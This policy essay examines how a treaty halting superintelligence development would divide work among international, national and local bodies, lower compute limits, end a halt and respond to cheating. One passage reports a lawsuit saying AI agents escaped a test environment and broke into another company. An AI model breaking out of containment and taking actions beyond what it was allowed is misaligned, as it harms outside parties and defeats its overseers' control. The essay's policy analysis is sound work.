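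National governments handle prosecution in most countries. To stop offenders from sheltering in a lenient country, the treaty could copy the conventions against torture and aircraft hijacking, which require a country that finds a suspect to either extradite that person or send the case to its own prosecutors.

An emergency halt has to happen within hours, so a national authority near the site should order it, and the technical body should be able to demand one if that authority hesitates. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). But a final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The bill also covers only models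 trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. Congress would have to add a breach of the treaty as a separate reason for a halt.

| Task | Would one lax jurisdiction defeat the purpose? | Who has the information and staff? | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Yes | The technical body and a few national testing institutes | International |
| Licensing developers | Yes | The technical body for training runs, national agencies for companies | International for large runs, national for companies |
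| Approving data centres | No, if sites must also register their chips | Local planners and electricity utilities | Local, with a national register |
| Inspecting sites | Yes | International inspectors, with national officials to get them in | International and national together |
| Hearing whistleblowers | No, if they can report elsewhere | Whichever office the insider trusts | All |
| Prosecuting offenders | Yes, if suspects can shelter there | National police and prosecutors, and state ones in some federations | National, with a duty to prosecute or extradite |
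| Ordering an emergency halt | Yes | National officials near the site | National, with the technical body able to demand it |

### How inspectors already share the work

Euratom and the IAEA carry out joint nuclear inspections. Companies send their records of nuclear material to the European Commission, which runs Euratom's part of the inspections and passes the information to the IAEA. At first, the two sets of inspectors duplicated much of each other's work. Since 1992 they have shared equipment and divided up tasks, though the IAEA still draws its own conclusions.

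The Commission can also punish a company without going through its government. In 1990 it put a German fuel plant under outside administration for four months because the plant had shipped enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it. Few international bodies have this kind of power over a private firm. But Euratom's inspectors have no authority over material meant for defence, so a European AI inspectorate built on the same lines could not inspect military data centres.

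Argentina and Brazil are a closer parallel to the United States and China, because they were rivals with secretive nuclear programmes. In 1991, when neither had joined the NPT, they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. A further agreement that year brought in the IAEA, which also inspects and reaches its own findings. That outside check matters because two neighbours may each prefer to go easy on the other. When Brazil screened its new centrifuges from view in 2004, it was the IAEA that objected, and the two sides settled on a compromise that left part of the equipment hidden.

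The MIRI draft provides for mutual inspections but has no body as independent as the IAEA, so if the United States and China both wanted to overlook a violation, no higher authority could object.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must name a national authority to deal with the inspectors in The Hague. Companies declare their chemicals to their own government, which compiles the country's declaration and escorts visiting inspectors. Governments can give the job to an existing office, as Ireland did with its workplace safety regulator. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, but the Commerce Department collects the companies' declarations.

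Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention names a national authority, which spares the international body from dealing with thousands of firms. An AI treaty should copy this arrangement, but it depends on each government doing its part. By 2019 almost every party had named an authority, but more than a third had not passed laws covering all the convention's main requirements. Syria had a national authority and still used chemical weapons.

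### The American dispute over state AI laws

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York has passed a similar law. Illinois lawmakers went further and required outside audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. None of the three states' measures limits the size of a model.

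The technology industry wants Congress to replace such laws with a single national standard, and President Trump has largely taken its side. The first attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the idea came back that November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's office, 2025).

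Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts.

The courts have not settled much. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, the only state law the order had named (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Three days later a judge granted a joint motion to suspend enforcement, according to AlgeriaTech. xAI argued, among other things, that Colorado was regulating companies outside its borders (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado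 AI Act* (2026) lists its other arguments). The same argument could threaten SB 53, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly penned pigs, including pigs raised in other states.

In September another judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. Neither case was about catastrophic risk.

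Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have become narrower. A draft from June 2026 would have displaced any state law that specifically regulated how developers build AI models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), would bar only new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text is not out yet, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January.

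Meanwhile, California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state is suing under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The FRONTIER Act would probably not have blocked these claims even in its July form, since it preserves laws that apply to every kind of business.

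The lawsuit is a good example of what a state can add. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. The suit is less useful as a deterrent. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The state could argue for a much larger count, and it also wants the profits from the alleged violations and an order to stop them. Still, it sued four months after the attack, which is too slow for enforcing a treaty that forbids superintelligence.

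### One rule or many?

The case for a single national rule is strongest for the work the treaty would limit. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that a large model is expensive to develop and the same model then serves customers everywhere, so different rules in each state would bring high costs and few local benefits. Federal agencies can also hire specialists more easily than fifty states can. And if states inspected training code themselves, each one would add another place where the code could leak.

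The economic benefits are harder to estimate. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on that assumption. The group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but most of those passed the year before dealt with matters such as fake sexual images and political advertising, not with training AI models.

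The best argument for letting states experiment is that they have acted while Congress has not. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when Obernolte and Trahan introduced a federal bill with many of the same features, including the 10²⁶ threshold, published safety plans and incident reports. Federal control can also fail everywhere at once if a president loses interest in enforcing the law.

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has usually stepped in after conflicting state laws began to multiply but before they became entrenched. In September 2025 they thought AI had not reached that point, but it is closer now that three legislatures have acted. Congress has often compromised. When it took over car emissions in 1967, it let California apply for permission to keep stricter rules, and manufacturers adapted to two standards. With food labels, it wrote one set of rules and let the states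 enforce them.

I would not let states experiment with looser training limits, because nobody could undo a failure. But they could safely try different rewards for whistleblowers or different rules for reporting accidents, and other governments could copy whatever worked.

The treaty needs to set only a floor, meaning a minimum standard that lets states or countries be stricter. It doesn't need a ceiling, which would bar them from going further. Suppose the treaty allowed training up to 10²⁴ FLOP and California allowed only 10²³. A company could obey California's limit or move to Nevada, and either way it would stay within the treaty's limit. The Montreal Protocol, for example, expressly lets its members take stricter measures than it requires.

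A few local rules that look strict could still undermine inspections or confidentiality. A state privacy law might stop a company from giving foreign inspectors its staff records, or a public-records law might force officials to release an inspection report. The treaty should override rules that obstruct inspectors or expose confidential information, and leave other stricter rules alone. Without that exception, a state legislature could shield a company from inspection while claiming to protect its workers.

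### One data centre in three places

A data centre with 5,000 H100 chips running at full speed could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half days, but it would need almost eight months to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP at which SB 53 applies. It would draw roughly 5 megawatts. Satellites don't reliably find data centres that small, so local records could be the best evidence that it exists.

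| | California | Ontario | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits the building | City or county | Municipality | City or county council, with appeal to a national planning commission |
| Controls the electricity | A local utility, usually under state regulation | Utilities under provincial control | National grid companies and regulator |
| Would pass the chip declaration to the treaty's technical body | A federal agency | A federal agency | A national agency, with a copy to the EU |
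| Would inspect | Treaty inspectors with federal escorts | Treaty inspectors with federal escorts | Treaty inspectors with Irish and perhaps EU officials |
| Would punish | Federal prosecutors, while the state could sue under its own laws | Federal or provincial prosecutors | The national prosecutor |

The city of Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, grants planning permission and owns the electricity utility. Its staff would know about a new data center long before a foreign inspector did, but they would have no duty to tell the inspector. Once the site was on the register, federal officials would bring the treaty's inspectors. If the owner refused them entry, the officials would need a warrant, as they do for chemical plants.

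A 2025 Ontario law gives the province's government a say over which data centres may connect to the grid. Federal supervision has a precedent there, since Canada's nuclear regulator already licenses reactors that belong to the province's power company. Who prosecutes violations would depend on how Parliament wrote the ban, because provincial prosecutors handle most Criminal Code cases and federal prosecutors handle most other federal offences. A law separate from the Criminal Code would be better, because it would leave most prosecutions to the federal government, which would have to answer to other countries for the result.

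Ireland has more reason than most countries to watch its data centres, which used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024. EU rules already require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, and this one would be about ten times that size. These annual reports do not include a count of AI chips, but the EU could add one. The EU would also have to deal with military sites, which the rules exempt.

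In all three places, planners examine a building's height, noise and water supply but do not count its chips. An owner who replaced ordinary servers with AI chips inside an existing data centre might not need new planning permission. The utility would be more likely to notice, because AI chips use much more power, so it should have to report sudden increases in use.

### What does a "federal" world body mean?

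The campaign behind the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI uses the language of federalism more than any other group. Its 2024 programme, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, aims to build a "global federal intergovernmental organization for AI" while "affirming the subsidiarity principle". It does not specify which tasks would go to the new body and which would stay with countries, provinces or cities. The founders would finalise the convention's mandate only after more than 50 states, representing at least half of the world's population and GDP, had joined.

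"Federal" and "intergovernmental" also imply different powers. An intergovernmental body like the IAEA deals with governments, while a federal government can license, tax and prosecute people directly. A federal AI agency could therefore shut the data centre in Santa Clara without the US government's permission. The US Constitution, which the campaign takes as its model, lists the powers of Congress, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people. The 2024 programme has no such list, so a government deciding whether to join could not tell how much power it would be giving up.

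The programme also claims too confidently that a federation reduces nobody's freedom. It argues that freedom, fairness and safety increased together in 1787. But the Constitution written that year also protected the slave trade until 1808 and required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery.

### Should states and cities have a formal voice?

Local governments would feel some of the treaty's effects directly. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, says communities already bear the burden of data centres' energy demand, water use and strain on infrastructure. The MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for moving chips into monitored sites could add to this burden. A local council that refused permission for a new building or a bigger power connection could also make its country miss the deadline.

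In 2022 councillors in South Dublin, Ireland, voted to keep new data centres out of the county, and a national minister overruled them. A government might have to overrule local councils to carry out the treaty, but it should first try to use existing sites and pay the towns that accept new ones.

Cities and provinces should not have a vote in the treaty's council, because there are thousands of them and some would have a strong interest in looser limits. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, gets a large share of its tax revenue from them. California's budget relies heavily on income tax from high earners, many of them in technology.

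The European Committee of the Regions is a better model. The EU's institutions must consult it on many proposals, and it can go to the EU's highest court if it thinks a law violates subsidiarity, but it has no veto. An advisory committee of states and cities could have the same right to comment on rules about where monitored data centres go. Local officials should also be able to report a suspicious site directly to the technical body. Otherwise, a city engineer who noticed an unexplained 5-megawatt connection might have to report it to the national government that was hiding the project.

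## How would the limits be changed or lifted?

The MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would protect less and less as training methods improved. If methods improved threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold in three years. The coalition would then have to lower its limit to about 4 × 10²² FLOP to keep the same abilities out of reach. The treaty therefore needs a quick way to tighten its limits. It also needs a way to loosen them if superintelligence ever becomes safe to build.

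### How fast a limit decays

The estimate of threefold a year is probably too low. It comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests and produced a central estimate of about sixfold a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025 and projected about 20× for the following year.

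The highest estimates come from fitting trend lines to data from a handful of models. Epoch AI says this method has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Most estimates also leave out much of the training that developers do after a model's first long run. Tenfold is a reasonable working figure, but a treaty should not depend on it.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | What matches a 10²⁴ FLOP run after three years | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
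|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.4 days |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10²¹ FLOP | 18 hours |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 hours |

The last column is the most worrying, because the draft relies on its 16-chip cap to make a 10²⁴ FLOP run on unmonitored hardware take two years. To preserve that delay, the coalition would have to shrink the permitted cluster as fast as it lowered the training limit. If both fell threefold a year, the permitted cluster would be smaller than one H100 after two and a half years. If they fell tenfold a year, it would be that small after about 14 months. Lowering the limits therefore works only as long as the research restrictions slow the decay. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments would probably need such restrictions for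 any halt longer than a few months.

A halt might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If nobody could train larger models, such gains should shrink. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolated from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also observed that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

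The coalition would cut its training limit far too deeply if it lowered the limit in line with the falling price of running a model. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of a fixed level of ability has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Much of that drop reflects cheaper hardware, companies' pricing, and extra training that developers do to make a model cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) divides out the fall in hardware prices to isolate the gain from better methods, which is only about 3.2-fold a year on one test of advanced science questions.

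*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a lower training limit would not stop developers from getting more out of a finished model by running it for longer, so the low cost of running models still matters. Existing models can also teach new ones. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation. The MIRI draft leaves large models in use and requires no permission for training runs below 10²² FLOP, so people could legally copy abilities into small models, though this would mostly spread abilities that already exist.

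Article XIII of the draft sensibly lets the technical body test newly trained models to measure how much ability a given amount of computation now produces. The coalition could then adjust its limits to measured progress instead of an uncertain forecast. But the tests cover only models that developers declare, so they would miss an improvement that somebody kept secret.

### Ways to change the numbers

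| Method | Who decides | Whom it binds | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment with new ratifications | Each country under its own constitution | Only countries that ratify | Usually years |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | A meeting of the parties | Every party | Roughly a year |
| Chemical weapons annex change | The parties, under a simplified procedure | Every party | 20 months in the best-known case |
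| MIRI draft, technical change | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it | Every party | Not specified |
| MIRI draft, emergency change | The director-general | Every party | Immediate, but lapses after 30 days without the council's approval |
| MIRI draft, amendment | The United States and China together | Every party | Takes effect once both agree |

The ozone treaty offers a direct comparison of the first two methods, because governments used both at a meeting in London in June 1990. They used adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covered. Those changes took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They added new chemicals by amendment, which needed ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992, and then only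 for countries that had ratified. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) noted that some provisions could be carried out only if the European Community and all its member states approved the amendment.

Under the *Montreal Protocol*, adjustments start from a scientific assessment, and the parties must receive each proposal at least six months before they meet. They try for consensus and vote only if that fails. An adjustment binds even the countries that opposed it, normally six months after official notice. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* changed the limit on a class of refrigerants by replacing the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight". An AI treaty could change 10²⁴ to 10²³ in the same way, but the two six-month periods would have to shrink to weeks because, at Epoch AI's rate, a limit becomes ten times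 weaker in a year.

The voting rule would affect who could block a change to the limits. Under the Montreal Protocol, adjusting the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals originally required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' consumption of those chemicals. The London amendment replaced the consumption condition with a requirement for majorities of both developing countries and the other parties. An AI treaty that copied the original rule, but counted computing power instead of chemical consumption, would give the United States a veto. The later rule would let poorer countries block a change together.

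Even an annex can take more than a year to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most closely controlled chemicals in an annex that its members can change without ratification. In October 2018, governments proposed adding the type of nerve agent used in the Salisbury attack that March. The change took effect in June 2020. *Article III* on the If Anyone Builds It website would similarly let a conference of all parties revise the proposed treaty's annexes when its executive council recommended it.

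The MIRI draft's emergency power is the only method fast enough for a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. If something similar happened during a halt, the director-general could lower the training limit, shrink the permitted cluster or widen the research restrictions the same day. But the change would lapse after 30 days if either the United States or China withheld approval, so a company could wait for the old limit to return. The draft also doesn't restrict emergency changes to tightening the rules. It would be safer to allow only tightening, and to keep each change in force for six months unless both council members cancelled it.

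The three-yearly review conferences are too infrequent for this work. In three years, the computation needed would fall 27-fold at the draft's own rate and a thousandfold at Epoch AI's. Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may need to be shorter. The conferences also could not change the limits. They would be more useful for letting other countries question the council's decisions.

### Can parliaments consent to rules that change?

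Under the MIRI draft, parties outside the council would receive an explanation of a proposed amendment but no vote on it. A legislature that ratified a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might find two years later that its universities needed permission for training runs a thousand times smaller. A Belgian regional parliament that had insisted on approving the original treaty would have no say in the change.

National courts might not enforce such changes. In 2006 an environmental group argued that American officials had allowed more of an ozone-depleting pesticide than the Montreal Protocol's parties had agreed to in decisions made after ratification. A federal appeals court ruled that American judges could not apply those decisions as law, partly because doing so might have meant that Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body. Congress had already avoided this problem for the treaty's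 main schedule. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out of a chemical if the protocol's schedule becomes faster. An AI law could likewise require a national agency to adopt any lower training limit that the coalition set.

Germany's Constitutional Court has allowed some flexibility too. In 2001 it let the government agree to a new NATO strategy without another vote in parliament, because the strategy stayed within the programme that parliament had approved.

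Parliaments could therefore approve a range instead of a single number. They might let the technical body lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, but require a new vote before it went any lower or began to restrict how people run models. Regional parliaments whose powers were affected would vote on the range once, before ratification. The range would last about four years if progress continued unchecked at threefold a year, or two years at tenfold. Either would give most legislatures enough time to consider the next step.

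Letting countries opt out of changes would respect their consent more fully. The World Health Organization's health regulations allow this, and the United States used that right in 2025 to reject a set of amendments. But a country that opted out of a lower training limit would become the obvious place to train models above that limit.

Loosening the limits should be harder than tightening them, because a coalition can reverse an unnecessary restriction but not the creation of a superintelligence. The MIRI draft requires the council's consensus for both. A better rule would let the technical body tighten limits within the approved range, but require new ratifications to raise them above the original level.

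### How a halt could end

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reviews how nine earlier treaties could end, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly had expiry dates or rules for withdrawal. An AI halt needs such conditions because most of its supporters hope it will one day be unnecessary.

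Finke judges conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria. A condition should track the real danger, even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate it. Everyone should be able to tell when it has been met. It should leave governments enough freedom that they are willing to sign, and it should preferably have worked in an earlier treaty. Finke ranks the first criterion highest and the last lowest, and finds no condition that does well on all four.

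A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the danger may not have passed by then. Developers could also spend the final months preparing to race. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s show how. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, the limits on battleships expired on 31 December 1936, and Britain began building two new battleships the next day.

If the halt could end only after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause an accident. A few years without serious accidents from today's models would also provide little evidence about the safety of much stronger ones.

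Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition for loosening the limits, but it is hard to judge. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. None found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too early.

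Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The halt would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree on them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

This is more practical than asking governments to settle the hardest scientific question before they sign. Its weakness is that the halt appears to lapse after five years if the parties agree on nothing, so a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposal and wait. The MIRI draft, by contrast, has no end date, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely, even after the danger had passed. Governments could still correct a halt that lasted too long, but not one that ended too early.

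Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse would have to be in place, and a cautious, globally monitored project would build the superintelligence. These conditions appear in the discussion around the draft treaty, not in its fifteen articles. As written, the American and Chinese governments could lift the halt for any reason they agreed on, including a plan to build superintelligence together.

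The Statement on Superintelligence also requires scientific consensus, along with strong public support, which neither Finke nor the MIRI draft requires. Opinion polls would be a poor legal test of that support because their results depend on how the question is worded and when it is asked. A vote in each country's legislature would be easier to verify, although in a one-party state it would be weak evidence of what the public wants.

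### Who would certify that it is safe?

AI companies know the most about their own models, but they would profit from ending the halt. The technical body's staff would have the opposite interest, since many of their jobs would depend on the halt. An independent council of scientists seems better, though governments would have to decide what to ask it. Finke considers asking whether ending the halt would raise the risk of catastrophe over the next 25 years. Governments might reject the answer because they were more worried about unemployment than the scientists were, or more willing to accept risk. A narrower question, such as whether a particular safety method works, would be easier to answer but would leave more for governments to decide.

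Experts may not have a consensus for the council to certify. Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts today to produce many contradictory answers, but still recommends one because it might reveal some common ground. The choice of experts could decide the result, so neither government should appoint a majority of the council. Council members should publish their disagreements, and a substantial minority should be able to withhold certification. Under the ozone treaty, scientists assess the evidence and governments decide what to do about it, which is a useful division of labour.

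Even an honest council would face the problem that, during the halt, researchers could test safety methods on existing models but not on the more powerful ones the methods are meant for, because nobody could train them. Finke envisages raising the limit gradually, so that scientists could study slightly stronger models at each step before allowing the next. The steps would have to be small, because a tenfold increase in permitted computing would add to whatever developers had gained from better training methods. If the resulting model turned out to be dangerous, lowering the limit again would not get rid of it.

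## What happens if a country cheats, stays out or leaves?

Under the MIRI draft, the response to suspected cheating starts with a request for an explanation and can end with an air strike on a data centre. The early steps are normal for an arms control treaty. An air strike would often break international law, and against a nuclear power it could start a war.

### From a question to sanctions

Any party that suspects another of a breach can notify it, with copies to the director-general and the executive council. The suspected country must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation.

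Five days is still a long time for a large data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s running at full speed could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours and do about 43 times that much computation before the answer was due. The technical body can pause a declared training run, but the draft has no rule to stop work at an undeclared site while the answer is pending, and it should add one.

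If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council can ask the technical body for more evidence, hold closed technical sessions, or order a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which in the draft include sabotage and military force. Scher and colleagues suggest that the council could also take its recommendations to the United Nations.

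The United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would instead let a majority of the council make the finding over any great power's objection. The veto is a serious weakness because Hoffman and colleagues found a link between enforcement and better results. If China concluded that the United States was cheating, the United States could block the finding, and China would have to act alone.

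### When the draft allows force

Article XII lets a single party act without asking the council first if it has "credible evidence" that a country, company or other group is building superintelligence in violation of the limits, or is about to. The party may then hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not the target has joined the treaty.

Under the draft treaty, a government must try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, except in emergencies. Any force must be necessary and proportionate, and a government may not use it to change a regime or take territory. It must publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these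 conditions, and the council reviews every action afterwards.

These safeguards have large gaps. The emergency exception could cover almost any case, because the drafters believe that superintelligence might arrive with little warning. The United States and China could each veto a finding that it had misused force. An unauthorised training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though it would be smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. Bombing a data centre over such a run would surely be disproportionate, but the attacker would be the first to decide whether it was.

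A limited right to act can go wrong, as it did in Cyprus. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each the right to act alone there, but only to restore the order the treaty had set up. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and its troops are still there.

### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids countries from threatening or using force against each other. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51, but training a model is not an armed attack, even if the model might later cause one.

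Many governments accept that a country may strike first when an attack is about to happen, although others read Article 51 literally. The usual test dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, argued that the need for self-defence had to be "instant" and "overwhelming", with no time for deliberation. A strike in the last hours of a training run might meet this test if the evidence of catastrophe were very strong, but a strike on a half-built data centre would not.

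In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to prevent a future nuclear weapon, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues cite more recent cases, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that governments are willing to attack dangerous programmes, but they don't settle whether the attacks were legal.

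Parties to the treaty might try to make the use of force against them lawful by consenting to it in advance. A government can invite foreign forces onto its territory, but it is doubtful that consent given in a treaty years earlier would still count if the government in office at the time of the attack objected. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A country that never joined would not have given this consent, and breaking a treaty does not by itself give other countries the right to attack the one that broke it.

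| Measure | Against a party | Against a country that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or buy AI services | Usually lawful, subject to trade agreements | Usually lawful, subject to trade agreements |
| Extra inspections | Lawful if the treaty provides for them | Needs its consent or a Security Council decision |
| Making it give up chips | Lawful if the treaty provides for it | Needs its consent or a Security Council decision |
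| Cyberattacks that destroy equipment | Probably a use of force, so the next row applies | Probably a use of force, so the next row applies |
| Military strikes | Need Security Council authority or a valid claim of self-defence | Need Security Council authority or a valid claim of self-defence |

The UN Security Council offers the best legal way to bind countries that stay out of the treaty. It can act against a threat to peace before any attack, and its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all countries to outlaw efforts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could ban large training runs in the same way, unless one of its five permanent members vetoed the measure. Each of the five could also veto any measure against itself.

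### Would threats prevent a race or start a war?

If China bombed an American data centre, the draft treaty would forbid the United States to retaliate as long as the attack met the conditions of Article XII. A president seems very unlikely to obey that rule. American commanders might not know whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads or whether more were coming.

The drafters acknowledge that similar treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. They made the threat explicit because they think clear consequences deter better, and because a written rule can include safeguards. Governments would at least know what might provoke an attack, and that other parties had agreed not to treat such an attack as aggression. But a published right to bomb data centres would make governments more reluctant to reveal where theirs are. A safer treaty would specify the sanctions in detail, require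 a council decision before any party used force under the treaty, and leave self-defence to the UN Charter.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could begin without a treaty. A country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate.

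*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to a race for AI with human-level general abilities. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's ability to retaliate. The attacker loses *I* by attempting the strike, and a further *D* from retaliation if it fails. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize for winning exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when the chance of success is one half, and 910 when it is one in ten. Strong retaliation therefore makes a first strike unattractive.

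Under the model's assumptions, the winner of the AI race becomes too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. A country that waits does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because its rival keeps developing AI. Sabotage could restore some restraint because it would happen before anyone had won, but only if rivals noticed the project in time and could do enough damage.

Hendrycks and Khoja defended the plan against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They would direct the threat mainly at fully automated AI research, and they think the threat's exact limits can stay vague. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt, since the largest data centres are hard to put underground and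 most companies have poor security.

David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, objected that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years, according to most projections. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a country that stops its project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined country to spend heavily on protection and might push it towards safer methods. Even if they are right, slowing a project achieves much less than halting it.

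*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence works only if the main governments share some basic beliefs, and that there is always a chance someone will fail to grasp them. It finds that both deterrence and an unrestrained race raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but reaches no conclusion about which is worse.

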